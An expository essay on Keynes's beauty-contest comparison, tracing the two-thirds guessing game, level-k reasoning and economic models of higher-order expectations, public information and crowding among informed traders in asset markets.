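# Keynes's beauty contest in asset markets and the limits of predicting what others expect

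## Keynes's comparison and the reasoning it calls for

In a Keynesian beauty contest, a person's reward depends on matching or anticipating the other participants' choices. The name comes from a comparison the British economist John Maynard Keynes made in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). He likened professional investors to readers entering a newspaper competition, who had to pick the faces that the other readers would pick in order to win. Economists have since used the idea to study share prices, inflation and central-bank policy, and have simplified it into a short number game that anyone can play.

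A share's fundamental value is the value of the payments it will make to someone who keeps it. Its price next quarter is whatever buyers will then pay, which depends on what those buyers expect, including what they expect of the buyers after them. An investor who plans to sell next quarter therefore has a reason to study other investors as well as the company. Economists have used theory, experiments, surveys and trading records to investigate whether studying other investors is profitable, and for how long once rivals do it too.

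### The chapter around the passage

The comparison comes in chapter 12, where Keynes asks how people form expectations of what an investment will earn over its life. He wrote that our basis for estimating what a railway, a copper mine or an Atlantic liner will yield in ten years "amounts to little and sometimes to nothing". This mattered less when owners ran their own firms, because someone who had built a factory was largely stuck with it. The stock exchange changed that by repricing firms every day and letting shareholders sell at that price. Keynes compared the result to a farmer who could take his capital out of farming after looking at the barometer and consider returning later in the week. The daily prices also affect real investment, because it makes no sense to build a new business for more than it costs to buy a similar one on the exchange.

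Keynes said that people price assets they know little about by relying on a convention. They assume that the present state of affairs will last unless they have specific reasons to expect a change. Nobody quite believes this, but as long as everyone acts on it, investors can treat today's price as correct given what people know, and expect only fresh news to move it. A shareholder then needs a view on the near-term news rather than the next ten years, since he can sell before much has happened. This reassures only individual shareholders, because shareholders as a group cannot all sell their stakes in the factory they jointly own.

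Keynes thought the convention fragile because many shareholders know nothing about the business they partly own, and trivial events move prices. He repeated a story that shares in American ice companies sold for more in summer, when profits are seasonally high. He argued that most professionals, instead of correcting such errors, try to foresee what the market will think of a share "three months or a year hence".

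Keynes gives the reason in a numerical example. Suppose an investor believes that a share's long-run yield justifies a value of 30, but expects the market to value it at 20 in three months. Keynes says it is not sensible to buy the share at its current price of 25. If the price fell to 20 as expected, a fund manager who had bought at 25 and had to show results at the end of the quarter would book a loss of 5, even if he was right about the dividends. The market's opinion matters even to an investor who means to hold the share for life, since he does better to wait and pay 20, provided he trusts his forecast of the market.

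Keynes used "enterprise" to mean forecasting what assets will yield over their whole life, and "speculation" to mean forecasting the psychology of the market. He called speculation the inevitable result of markets in which everyone can sell quickly, rather than a result of stupidity. He thought it didn't require dupes, because professionals can play it among themselves. He compared it to Musical Chairs, which the players enjoy even though they all know that somebody will end up without a seat.

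### Three degrees of guessing

In Keynes's contest, a newspaper prints a hundred photographs and asks its readers to choose the six prettiest faces. The prize goes to the reader whose choice comes nearest to the average preferences of all the competitors. A reader who votes for her own favourites reasons at the first degree and wins only if her taste is typical. At the second degree, she considers which faces most people find prettiest. But if the other competitors also understand the rules, they won't vote for their own favourites either, so at the third degree she has to anticipate "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". Keynes believed that some people practise the fourth, fifth and higher degrees.

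The same levels of reasoning apply to a share. A first-order belief is what a person expects of the asset itself, such as the dividends it will pay. A second-order belief is what she expects others to expect, and a third-order belief is what she expects others to expect of others. Beliefs of the second order and above are called higher-order beliefs. Fund managers may care about them because they want to buy what other investors will come to value. Richard Thaler, a behavioural economist, observes in Chicago Booth's *Keynes’s ‘Beauty Contest’* (2015) that some managers say they buy cheap stocks and others say they buy growing companies, while no one sets out to buy expensive stocks or shrinking companies. In his account, they all want stocks that other investors will later decide are worth more, usually within a few years or even a few months.

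### What Keynes claimed, and what he left open

Keynes made a narrower claim than the one readers often take from the passage, that share prices are nothing but opinion about opinion. He wrote that it is "by no means always the case" that speculation predominates over enterprise, though he thought the risk grew as markets became better organised and called the influence of speculation in New York enormous. He also raised the objection that a skilled investor who ignores the game and buys on long-run prospects will eventually take the other players' money. He answered that such investors exist, and that it matters greatly to a market whether they dominate. But they face heavier work and larger risks, they cannot safely borrow as much, and the committees that employ them will think them rash if they succeed and show little mercy if they fail. Near the end of the chapter he warned against concluding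 that everything depends on waves of irrational psychology.

Keynes's evidence was thin. He called the discussion a digression that had to rest on observation of markets, and much of that observation is hearsay. He introduced the ice-company story with "It is said" and the remark that Americans seldom invest for income with "one is told". The passage is best read as an argument about incentives. If investors can sell at any moment, and their employers judge them over short periods, they are rewarded for predicting other investors. Keynes did not settle the empirical question of how far this pushes prices from fundamental value.

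Another important difference between the contest and a share market is that the faces have no true value, while a share pays its holder dividends whatever the crowd thinks. Mauersberger, Nagel and Bühren (2019), in *Bounded rationality in Keynesian beauty contests*, point out that any face can win if everybody picks it. Even if the organiser ranked the faces and paid the winners more for agreeing on a prettier one, a group that had settled on a plain face would stay there, because anyone who switched alone would earn nothing.

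Keynes also did not explain where the guessing stops. A competitor who has reached the third degree has good reason to suspect that others have reached it too, and so to try the fourth. Keynes mentions people who do this but does not take the point further. Bühren and Frank (2009), in *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest*, say that his game "has no rational solution", which they think reflects his intentions well. It would be more exact to say that the game has too many solutions, and that competitors cannot settle on one by reasoning alone.

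### A version that can be calculated

Economists changed the contest to give it a definite answer. Each player in a large group writes down a number from 0 to 100 without seeing the others' numbers. The prize goes to whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average of all the numbers. If three players guess 20, 30 and 40, the average is 30, two-thirds of that is 20, and the player who guessed 20 wins.

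In 1981 the French magazine *Jeux & Stratégie* ran a puzzle competition in which 4,078 readers tied for first place. To break the tie without producing another, its chief editor, Alain Ledoux, asked each of them for a whole number between 1 and 1,000,000,000, with the win going to the number closest to two-thirds of the average. The economist Alvin Roth reports in *Nagel's guessing/beauty contest game* (2009) that the average was about 134.8 million, which made the target about 89.9 million, or 9 per cent of the maximum. Economists did not know of this contest for decades. According to *A Historical Note on the Beauty Contest* (Bühren, Frank and Nagel, 2012), Ledoux was identified as the game's inventor because he happened to be one of the chess players who entered an online run of it.

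The guessing game entered economics by another route. The French game theorist Hervé Moulin used it in a 1986 book to illustrate which choices a player can justify by reasoning about other rational players, and *Inspired and inspiring* (Nagel, Bühren and Frank, 2017) places him at the centre of the game's initial inspiration. Rosemarie Nagel encountered the game as a demonstration in a game-theory class and then took it into the laboratory. Her paper *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995) supplied the model of reasoning that most later work starts from.

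That model needs the idea of a best response, which is the choice that gives a player the best result given what she expects the others to do. Suppose a player thinks the others do not understand the game and will choose numbers at random. Random numbers between 0 and 100 average 50, so her best response is two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. Strictly, it is a little lower because her own number pulls the average down, and in a group of 15 it is 32.6. Nagel notes this correction but sets it aside, having seen no sign that players attempt it. A player who expects everyone else to reason this way and choose 33.3 will choose 22.2. One who expects 22.2 will choose 14.8, and one who expects 14.8 will choose 9.9.

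Economists call this level-k reasoning. Level-0 players follow some simple rule, and each level-k player best-responds to players at level k minus 1. With a start of 50, the guess at level k is

50 × (2/3)^k

which falls below 1 at the tenth level and never quite reaches 0. The choice of 50 is an assumption, which Nagel defends both as the average of random picks and as a number that stands out. In a market the natural candidate for a starting point would be Keynes's convention, with today's price as the thing people assume will continue.

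*Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) matches the levels to Keynes's degrees by treating a vote for one's own favourite face as level 0. The numbering is confusing because levels start from zero, while degrees and orders of belief start from one. Nagel adds to the confusion by calling a belief about the other players "first-order", which makes sense in a game with no asset to hold a belief about.

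| Keynes's degree | Question an investor asks about a share | Order of belief | Level | Guess in the number game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | What will it pay if I keep it? | First | 0 | 50 |
| Second | What do others expect it to pay? | Second | 1 | 33.3 |
| Third | What do others think others expect? | Third | 2 | 22.2 |
| Fourth | What do others think others expect of others? | Fourth | 3 | 14.8 |

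A player can do worse by reasoning too many levels ahead. If everybody else in a large group guesses 33.3, the target is 22.2 and the level-2 player wins. A level-4 player who guesses 9.9 misses the target by 12.3, while the level-1 players miss it by only 11.1, so she does worse than players who reasoned less. A player does best when she reasons one level further than the others, so she needs to know how far they have gone.

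The assumption that everyone else reasons exactly one step behind is also crude. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues, 2026) presents the level-k rule alongside a variant that economists call the cognitive hierarchy, in which a player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. A level-2 player who thinks that half the others are at level 0 and half at level 1 expects an average of 41.7 and guesses 27.8 instead of 22.2.

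### Why the reasoning leads to zero

Players can also reason towards 0 without guessing where the others start. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7. A number above 66.7 can therefore never do better than 66.7 and will sometimes do worse, so a rational player can rule it out. If all the players do this, the average cannot exceed 66.7 and the target cannot exceed 44.4, so they can rule out everything above 44.4 as well. Further rounds lower the limit to 29.6, 19.8, 13.2 and so on towards 0, the only number that is never ruled out.

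Each round of elimination requires the player to assume more about the others. She can cross out the numbers above 66.7 without knowing anything about the other players. Crossing out those above 44.4 requires her to believe that the others are rational. For 29.6, she must also believe that they believe one another to be rational, and reaching 0 takes an unlimited chain of such beliefs. Level reasoning starts from 50 and elimination from 100, which helps an experimenter tell the two apart. Nagel notes that a target of two-thirds of the average makes this possible. With a target of half the average, the first elimination would land on 50, where the levels begin.

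Zero is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Suppose everyone guesses 3. Two-thirds of the average is then 2, so any one player would rather have said 2. If everyone says 2, each would rather have said 1.33. The one number that equals two-thirds of itself is 0. (Where the rules allow only whole numbers, everyone choosing 1 is an equilibrium too, since 1 is closer to two-thirds than 0 is.)

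Guessing 0 is a best response if everyone else guesses 0, but most people playing for the first time choose well above that. Roth notes that someone who cleverly picks zero will know that she is smarter than the others but will not win. This problem arises only with three or more players, because when two people play, the lower number always wins and 0 is safe whatever the opponent does. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) explains that with more than two players, the choice among the numbers left after the first elimination depends entirely on what a player believes about her opponents. She faces a pure form of strategic uncertainty, since she knows the rules completely but still does not know what to guess.

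### How close the game is to Keynes, and to a market

The number game has a different target from Keynes's contest, although Thaler calls the two formally identical. Players in the number game aim for two-thirds of the average, while those in Keynes's version aim for the average itself. Nagel shows that when the target is the average and there are more than two players, any number that everyone chooses is an equilibrium. If the others average 50, the best response is 50, and so is the best response to that, so an observer cannot tell a player who has thought four steps ahead from one who has not thought at all. The factor of two-thirds makes the steps visible, but it also changes the aim from agreeing with the crowd to getting slightly ahead of it. That change may make the game a better model of markets, because Keynes's professional tries to see a change in valuation shortly before the public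 does, and the photograph contest leaves out timing. Nagel likens the downward drift of guesses to markets in which it matters to act slightly earlier than the competition.

Dividends are still missing from the game, but a constant added to the target can stand in for them. In *Bounded Rationality in Keynesian Beauty Contests*, a set of slides for a Bank of Canada workshop, Nagel, Mauersberger and Bühren (2019) add 10 and suggest reading it as something like a fundamental value. Players now aim at 10 more than two-thirds of the average, and the equilibrium moves from 0 to 30, because 30 is 10 more than two-thirds of itself. Since 10 is one-third of 30, the target is also a weighted average that puts one-third of the weight on a fixed value of 30 and two-thirds on the average guess.

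From a starting guess of 50, the next four levels are 43.3, 38.9, 35.9 and 34.0, with each step closing a third of the remaining distance to 30. If the crowd's weight were nine-tenths instead, four steps would get a player only to 43.1. The more a reward depends on other people and the less on dividends, the more slowly reasoning moves players away from their starting guess. When the whole weight is on the crowd, as in Keynes's photograph contest, the guess stays at 50 however many steps anyone takes.

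## Theory: how beliefs about beliefs enter a price

Players in the number game can base their guesses only on what they expect other players to guess. Investors also have information about what a share will pay, and in the standard theory Keynes's higher degrees affect its price only when investors know different things. To see why, suppose that they all know the same things, and ignore interest and any reward for bearing risk. Each investor will pay today what she expects tomorrow's buyers to pay, those buyers will pay what they expect the next buyers to pay, and so on until the share pays out.

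When all investors have the same information, the law of iterated expectations reduces this chain to a single expectation. Under this rule of probability, what a person expects today to believe tomorrow must equal what she believes today. If she thinks that tomorrow's news will, on average, leave her valuing the share at 110, she should value it at 110 already. Since investors share the same information, predicting another investor's opinion is the same task as predicting one's own. Today's price then equals the expected payout, and an investor who reasons at the third degree reaches the same number as one who reasons at the first.

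Many models of asset prices assume a single representative investor, so higher-order beliefs can't appear in them. In *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, Allen, Morris and Shin (2006) worked out what happens to the chain of beliefs about beliefs when investors have different information.

### Why the average behaves differently

Suppose a share will pay an unknown amount v. Everyone knows that v comes from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean y. All investors see this mean and know that the others see it, so it is a public signal. Each investor also sees a private signal x that no one else sees, equal to v plus her own error. The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error, so more accurate signals have higher precision. Call the precision of the public signal a and that of each private signal b.

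An investor's best estimate of v weights the two signals by their precision:

(1 − w)y + wx, where w = b/(a + b)

Across a large number of investors, the private errors cancel out, so the average private signal is v. The average expectation is therefore (1 − w)y + wv.

Now ask one investor to guess that average. She knows y and w but not v, so she has to use her own estimate of v in its place:

(1 − w)y + w[(1 − w)y + wx] = (1 − w²)y + w²x

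Averaging these guesses replaces x with v again, and every further round multiplies the weight on v by another w. The k-th order average expectation is

(1 − w^k)y + w^k v

Suppose the public mean is 100, the true value is 120 and the signals are equally precise, so that w is 1/2. The average investor expects the share to pay 110. On average, investors expect the average expectation to be 105. The third-order expectation is 102.5 and the fourth is 101.25, so each further order moves the forecast half as far as the one before.

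An investor who sees a public signal of 100 and a private signal of 120 estimates the value at 110, because her private signal may be too high. For the same reason, she expects other investors' private signals to average 110, and expects those investors to move their estimates halfway towards 100, as she did. She therefore expects the average estimate to be 105. She gives the two signals equal weight when she forecasts the value, but gives the public signal three-quarters of the weight when she forecasts average opinion. The public signal is a better guide to opinion than to value because everyone has seen it, so any error in it affects all their estimates.

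The law of iterated expectations still holds for every individual here, but it fails for the average expectation because no single person holds it. Much more accurate private information slows the movement towards the public mean but does not stop it. If private signals were nine times as precise as the public mean, the fourth-order expectation would still be 113.1, but very high orders would end up at 100. Allen and colleagues note that, with some distributions, expectations do not move towards the public signal at every step. But as long as people start from the same prior beliefs, sufficiently high orders approach what someone with only the public information would expect.

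The halving applies to the forecast, not to profit. The formula contains no prices at which anyone could trade, so we cannot use it to determine whether a trader who works out the fourth order earns more or less than one who stops at the second.

### A market of short-horizon traders

To connect this chain to a price, Allen and colleagues built a market in which traders care about the next price rather than the final value. The asset trades at dates 1 to T and pays v at date T + 1. A new generation of traders arrives at each date, buys the asset, sells it to the next generation at the following date and leaves. Traders who sell before the asset pays v are called short-horizon traders. Each trader knows the public mean, every price up to and including today's, and one private signal.

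The market also includes noise traders, whose orders reflect no information about value and make the supply of the asset random. Without this randomness, the price would reveal v, and investors would no longer have different information.

The derivation starts at the end. Traders at date T will receive v, and each buys in proportion to the gap between her estimate of v and the price. They also dislike risk, so they buy less when they are less certain. Setting total demand equal to the random supply s_T gives

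p_T = Ē_T[v] − (Var_T(v)/τ)s_T

Here Ē_T is the average expectation at date T, Var_T(v) is the remaining uncertainty about v, and τ measures how willing traders are to take risk. The second term is a discount, because if noise traders sell more than usual, the price has to fall before cautious traders will hold the extra shares.

Traders at date T − 1 will receive p_T rather than v. They expect next period's random supply to be zero on average, so the price they set depends on their average expectation of the next generation's average expectation. Repeating the step back to any date t gives

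p_t = Ē_t Ē_{t+1} … Ē_T[v] − (Var_t(p_{t+1})/τ)s_t

Keynes's third and higher degrees now enter the price, even though every trader in the model is fully rational. Traders also learn from prices, which makes the full solution more complicated than the formula for w^k, but the pattern is the same. Averaged over the random supply, the price is a mixture of y and v, and the weight on y shrinks from one date to the next, so the price moves slowly towards the true value. At every date before the last, the average price is further from v than the average trader's own estimate of v. Past prices are also public information, and they too get more weight than a good statistical forecast of v would give them.

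The simplest case is the limit in which traders become extremely averse to risk. They trade so cautiously that others can learn almost nothing from prices, and the average price follows the earlier formula, with k equal to the number of trading dates left, counting the current one. With four dates and the numbers above, the average price is 101.25, then 102.5, 105 and 110, after which the asset pays 120. The average trader's estimate of v is 110 on every date. These figures are averages over many possible histories. In any one history in this case, the supply term would be large enough to obscure them.

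Allen and colleagues compare the drift to momentum in real share prices, the tendency of returns to continue in the same direction for up to about a year. But the drift is not an obvious chance to make money, because the average trader does not expect it. At the third date the price averages 105. The average trader thinks v is 110 but expects her successors to shade their estimates towards 100, so she expects the price to be 105 at the next date too. It rises to 110 on average only because v is really 120, and an observer who knew v could predict the rise.

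The effect fades as traders approach indifference to risk, or as their private signals become very precise. In both cases they trade so aggressively on small differences between price and value that prices reveal v. The effect also depends on traders having short horizons. Allen and colleagues solved a two-date version in which the same people trade at both dates and consume only at the end. When supply is very noisy, the average price is the same at both dates and equals the average estimate of value. In the running example, the average price is 110 at both dates, whereas short-horizon traders would produce 105 and then 110. A long-horizon trader who expects to want shares at the second date buys them at the first to hedge the risk she will take on later, so she acts as if there were no second round of trading.

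Real investors fall somewhere between these cases. Allen and colleagues point out that a beauty contest can arise if only some traders need their money before the asset pays out. They add that fund managers may have short horizons because of how clients judge them, which was Keynes's point about committees. They also cite simulations by Bacchetta and van Wincoop in which the choice between short and long horizons made little quantitative difference. The model proves that rational traders can produce a beauty contest, but it doesn't measure how strong the contest is in any actual market. It also doesn't produce the sudden run-up and crash that models of riding a bubble try to explain.

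### Measuring the gap

A share normally pays dividends for many years rather than one lump at the end. In *Higher Order Expectations in Asset Pricing*, Bacchetta and van Wincoop (2008) extend the analysis to an asset that lasts forever. In their price equation, a dividend due in two periods enters through a second-order expectation, one due in three periods through a third-order expectation, and so on. They compute the price that would result if the average investor's own expectation replaced each of these, and call the difference between the actual price and this benchmark the higher-order wedge.

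In the running example with two trading dates left, the average estimate of v is 110 and the second-order expectation is 105, so the wedge is −5. Bacchetta and van Wincoop show that the wedge can always be reduced to a first-order mistake, the average investor's error about other investors' private signals. Here the private signals average 120, but the average investor expects them to average 110, an error of −10. Investors give their signals a weight of one half, so half of that error enters the price.

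In both the example and the full model, the wedge is largest when private signals are of middling quality, because investors ignore worthless signals and do not misjudge perfect ones. The wedge in the example is w(1 − w) times the distance between y and v, so it falls from 5 at w = 1/2 to 1.8 at w = 0.1 or w = 0.9. In the full model, the wedge disappears if private signals concern only the next dividend. Today's signals are then useless tomorrow, and an investor has no reason to think that tomorrow's market will make a mistake she can foresee.

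The wedge also makes prices less volatile than the benchmark, which is a problem for the view that the beauty contest explains highly volatile markets. Investors can see the price and would use it to correct any forecast errors correlated with it, so their remaining errors are uncorrelated with the price. The wedge consists of these errors, so it is uncorrelated with the price too. Since the benchmark is the price minus the wedge, its variance is the variance of the price plus the variance of the wedge.

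Less volatile prices are not necessarily more accurate. In Bacchetta and van Wincoop's numerical illustration, the wedge mostly weakens the price's response to news about future dividends and strengthens its response to random supply. When investors receive private signals about dividends 50 periods ahead, the correlation between the price and the present value of future dividends is 0.29, compared with 0.82 for the benchmark. This effect is large, but the parameters are illustrative and don't come from market data, and the effect is small when private signals concern dividends only a few periods ahead. The benchmark is also an accounting device rather than the price in another possible market, so the comparison doesn't show that prices would swing more if investors stopped thinking about each other.

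### Forecasting the forecasts of others

Bacchetta and van Wincoop could solve their model because its investors are uncertain about only a limited number of past and future shocks. Townsend (1983), in *Forecasting the Forecasts of Others*, studied a harder version of the problem, in which firms in separate markets decide how much capital to install. Demand in each market combines a lasting component, common to the whole economy, with a temporary local one. Firms want to tell the two apart because a temporary rise in demand does not justify new capital.

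Prices in other markets contain clues about the common component. But those prices depend on how much capital firms there have installed, which depends on what those firms believe. To interpret the prices, firms in the first market need to estimate beliefs in the second. Firms in the second market are also watching the first, so their beliefs include estimates of the first market's beliefs, and so on without end. Townsend called this an infinite regress. It is a practical problem because the standard technique for updating such estimates, the Kalman filter, tracks a finite list of unknown quantities, and here the list appears to be infinite.

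Townsend avoided this problem by assuming that everybody learns the true shocks after a fixed delay. In his calculations, a pure measurement error in the published average price could affect investment for a long time, even when firms learned the truth after only two periods.

Some of these problems later proved easier than they look. Pearlman and Sargent (2005), in *Knowing the Forecasts of Others*, solved one of Townsend's models with a finite number of unknowns. The firms in that model all make the same forecast of the common component, so "they know the beliefs of others because they share them". Prices reveal so much that private information effectively becomes common knowledge, and the higher-order beliefs vanish as they do when everyone starts with the same information.

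Chahrour and Jurado (2024), in *Revisiting the Forecasts of Others*, prove that no finite list of quantities can describe the equilibrium in the version that troubled Townsend, where firms see the average price with some error. They also confirm the earlier finding that the regress disappears when firms see the right average price exactly, which economists often took to mean that the regress had been a false alarm, and they extend that finding to markets that differ in several ways. A price index with the wrong weights can also stop prices from revealing everything, even if firms observe the index perfectly.

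The infinite list may matter little in practice. Chahrour and Jurado compared Townsend's economy with one in which firms receive a noisy signal about demand directly, rather than through a price that depends on other firms' beliefs. The second economy needs only a finite list. With Townsend's parameter values, output and prices in both economies responded to shocks in almost the same way, although Chahrour and Jurado warn that this may not hold in other models.

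Babichenko (2026), in *Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others*, avoids the regress in another way, which he explains by analogy with poker. One can describe what each player believes about the order of the shuffled deck, rather than listing what she thinks about the others' hands and what she thinks they think about hers. Her beliefs about other people's beliefs then follow from how their information depends on the same shuffle. This method can handle participants large enough for their actions to change what others learn, whereas the traders in the earlier market models are too small to affect anything.

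In Babichenko's main example, two players try to push a quantity in opposite directions, and each sees it only through noise. A player gains by moving the quantity and also by misleading her opponent about where it is. Pooling their information makes both players better off, and the gain is about ten times what it is when they want the same outcome. Most of the benefit here comes from reducing the incentive to manipulate rather than from better estimates. The example is a stylised tug-of-war and not a model of a stock exchange, but it captures a large trader's ability to influence the opinions she is trying to predict, which the other models leave out.

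### Different models instead of different information

In all these theories, investors disagree because they have different private information. The Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz objected that this describes markets in widely followed assets poorly. Investors in a stock index mostly see the same published data, and he argued that they disagree because they interpret it with different models of the economy. Two analysts can read the same earnings report and make different forecasts because one thinks high profit margins will last and the other thinks they will fall back to normal.

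If another investor is more optimistic because she has seen something I haven't, her optimism is evidence, and I should raise my own estimate. If I think she has the wrong model, I have no reason to change my mind about the share, but I may still buy it because her opinion will affect the price at which I can sell. Kurz's investors are therefore in a beauty contest too, but prices do much less to bring their opinions together. Another difficulty with theories of private information is that economists rarely see the signals these theories assume, while surveys can at least record disagreement.

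Golub and Morris (2020), in *Expectations, Networks, and Conventions*, treat both kinds of disagreement together and add a network of whose opinion matters to whom. This suits markets in which dealers trade directly with particular partners instead of through an exchange. They study what average expectations approach as their order becomes very high. If people have different information but the same prior beliefs, average expectations approach the expectation under the common prior, which is 100 in the running example, regardless of the network.

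If people have the same information but different priors, the limit is a weighted average of their opinions, with weights that depend on the network. A person has more weight if others want more strongly to match her, especially if those others have a lot of weight themselves. Suppose two dealers value an asset at 100 and a third values it at 140. Each of the first two sends three-quarters of her trades to the third dealer and a quarter to the other, while the third splits her trades equally between them. The third dealer's opinion then has a weight of 3/7, and the limit is 117.1, compared with a simple average of 113.3.

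Combining different priors with private signals gives a stranger result, which Golub and Morris call the tyranny of the least-informed. Suppose two traders deal only with each other and agree on how accurate their signals are, but start from different priors. The first puts 99 per cent of the weight on her signal and 1 per cent on her prior, and the second puts 90 per cent on his signal and 10 per cent on his prior. Both know the value quite accurately. But each time the chain of expectations passes through the second trader, a tenth of the remaining weight goes to his prior, compared with a hundredth for the first. After many rounds, his prior has about nine-tenths of the total weight and the true value has almost none.

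Optimism can spread along the chain in a similar way. If everyone thinks the people they trade with are slightly more optimistic than they are themselves, very high-order expectations can climb close to the highest valuation anyone might hold. Golub and Morris show that this can still happen when people whose valuations are already near the highest are somewhat pessimistic, and calculate how much pessimism is possible. Their results describe the limit in which people care almost entirely about each other's opinions. When the asset's own payments carry more weight, lower orders of belief matter more and these effects weaken.

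### When more public information does harm

If traders give public information too much weight, publishing more of it might make matters worse. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin made this argument in *The Social Value of Public Information* (2002), before their work with Allen on prices. It uses a simple beauty contest, which Hellwig and Veldkamp, in *Knowing What Others Know*, write in a convenient form. Each person chooses an action to keep the following as small as possible:

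(1 − r)(action − v)² + r(action − average action)²

The number r measures how much people care about matching one another. Each person's best choice is (1 − r) times their expectation of v, plus r times their expectation of the average action. Since everyone else chooses in the same way, each choice depends on all orders of belief, with less weight on the higher ones. In the running example with r = 3/4, the average action is 104, although the average estimate of v is 110.

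Morris and Shin measured social welfare by how close actions come to v. They left out the gains from matching other people, because in their set-up one person's gain was another's loss. A more precise public signal tells people more about v, but it also draws them away from their private signals. Errors in the private signals cancel out across the population, while the error in the public signal doesn't, because everybody shares it.

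Suppose r is 3/4 and each private signal has an error variance of 1. With no public signal, the average squared distance between actions and v is 1. Adding a public signal with an error variance of 8 raises it to 1.33, so people do worse with the extra information. If the public signal's error variance is 2, the average is again 1, and if it is 1, the same as for the private signals, the average falls to 0.68.

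Central bankers took an interest in the argument because it seemed to support saying less. The economist Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the model mostly supports openness. A small improvement in public information does harm only if r is above 1/2 and the ratio of public to private precision is below (2r − 1)(1 − r). That expression is never larger than 1/8, so harm requires each person's private information to be more than eight times as precise as the public information. Svensson also pointed out that people are always better off with public information than without it if it is at least as accurate as their private information, and he considered equal accuracy a conservative assumption.

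The result also depends on leaving the gains from agreement out of welfare. If welfare includes the whole of Hellwig and Veldkamp's expression, the average loss is (1 − r)/(a + (1 − r)b), which falls as public precision a rises, so more accurate public information always helps. Including those gains makes sense for people who really benefit from acting alike, such as firms adopting a common standard. Morris and Shin's welfare measure fits short-term trading better, because a trader who correctly guesses the next price gains largely at the expense of whoever took the other side.

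## Theory: why the gain from out-predicting others shrinks

The claim that out-predicting other investors has diminishing returns can mean three things. The first is that reasoning more deeply than one's rivals stops helping, as in the number game, where a level-4 player does worse than the level-1 players around her. The second is that each further order of belief changes the forecast by less, as when average expectations moved from 110 to 105 and then to 102.5. The third is that each trader gains less because more traders use the same information or method, which is known as crowding.

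Crowding can shrink profits even if every trader reasons perfectly and forecasts correctly, so a trader cannot escape it just by thinking harder.

### Several traders with the same information

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) presents a model that economists still use to value private information. One trader knows what a share will pay. She trades alongside noise traders, and dealers set the price. The trader acts over many rounds, but one round is enough to show the effect of crowding if N traders share her knowledge.

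Suppose the dealers think the share is worth 100 on average, while the informed traders know its true value v. Everyone sends in an order. The dealers see only the total, so they cannot tell informed orders from noise. Competition between dealers keeps their expected profit at zero, which means that they set the price at their best estimate of v given the total order:

price = 100 + λ × (total order)

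The number λ measures how far each extra share ordered moves the price. An informed trader wants to buy more when v is above the price, but her own buying pushes the price up. If each of the other informed traders buys β(v − 100) shares, her most profitable order x satisfies

(v − 100) − λ(N − 1)β(v − 100) − 2λx = 0

Since all N traders face the same problem, x must also equal β(v − 100), and so β = 1/(λ(N + 1)). On average, their combined orders move the price N/(N + 1) of the way from 100 to v. The dealers' zero-profit condition then fixes λ. Writing σ_v for the volatility (standard deviation) of the share's value and σ_u for the volatility of the noise traders' orders, the expected profits are

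total profit = σ_v σ_u × √N/(N + 1)

profit per trader = σ_v σ_u × 1/(√N(N + 1))

| Informed traders | Average price if the share is worth 120 | Total profit (in units of σ_v σ_u) | Profit per trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 116 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 118 | 0.3 | 0.033 |

If the value has a standard deviation of $10 and the noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares, the unit is $10,000. A lone trader then expects to make $5,000. With four traders, each expects to make $1,000, and with nine, each expects to make $333.

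Each of the four traders earns only 0.1, less than a quarter of the lone trader's 0.5, because she ignores the harm her buying does to the others. The four could each get 0.125 by agreeing to trade less, but if the dealers kept the same pricing rule, any one trader could raise her profit to 0.195 by secretly ordering two and a half times her agreed share. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, 2023) find that AI traders with private information can sustain profits above the competitive level without agreement or communication. That would reduce the loss from crowding but not remove it, since even perfect collusion only lets the four split what one trader could have earned alone.

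Dealers break even, so the informed traders' total profit equals the noise traders' losses, however accurate the forecasts are.

Information also reaches the price sooner when more rivals have it. Kyle's lone trader spreads her orders over many rounds, so the price gradually absorbs what she knows. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, show that several traders who share long-lived information compete so aggressively that most of it reaches the price very quickly, or immediately if they can trade continuously.

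Crowding is much weaker when traders know different things. Suppose nine traders each have a signal of the share's value, with independent errors whose variance is three times that of the value. In the same one-round model, each trader earns 0.042, compared with 0.033 when all nine know the value exactly.

The algebra also applies to a beauty contest if v stands for the price next month's buyers will pay. A trader who has correctly worked out what the crowd will think has a valuable signal, but it becomes less valuable to her when other traders work out the same thing.

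### Why gains stop at the cost of information

As N grows, the profit per trader in the formula approaches zero. But investors have to spend money to learn anything, and in 1980 Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz modelled a market in which they choose whether to do so. Investors who pay receive a signal about a share's return. The others rely on the price, which reflects the signal imperfectly because the supply of shares is partly random. As more investors pay, the price becomes a better guide to the return, so investors have less reason to pay. In equilibrium, investors are equally well off whether or not they buy the signal, after subtracting its cost.

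Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that prices cannot reflect all information if information is costly. If they did, nobody would pay for information they could read from the price for free, and the price would then have no information to reflect. Some mispricing has to remain to compensate those who do the research.

The same reasoning gives the number of traders in Kyle's market. If the information costs 0.05 in the units above, six traders can enter and earn 0.058 each before costs. A seventh would reduce that to 0.047, which is less than the information costs, so she stays out. Halving the cost makes room for eleven traders, and the price then moves 92 per cent of the way to the true value instead of 86 per cent. The expected gain before costs therefore settles near the cost of the information, leaving a gain near zero after costs. A trader whose research costs less than the last entrant's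 still keeps the difference.

Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, applies this reasoning to computing power. In his model, all investors can see the same public records, but those with more capable AI can extract more from them. In the exactly solvable version of the model, an upgrade is worth only what the extra analysis reveals beyond the price and the investor's other information. Once rivals have traded on the same analysis, much of it is already in the price. Shimao also simulated markets in which neural networks learned to forecast and then traded. As more of them adopted the stronger forecasting system, the gain from upgrading fell by 44 per cent, from 0.0213 to 0.0119 units.

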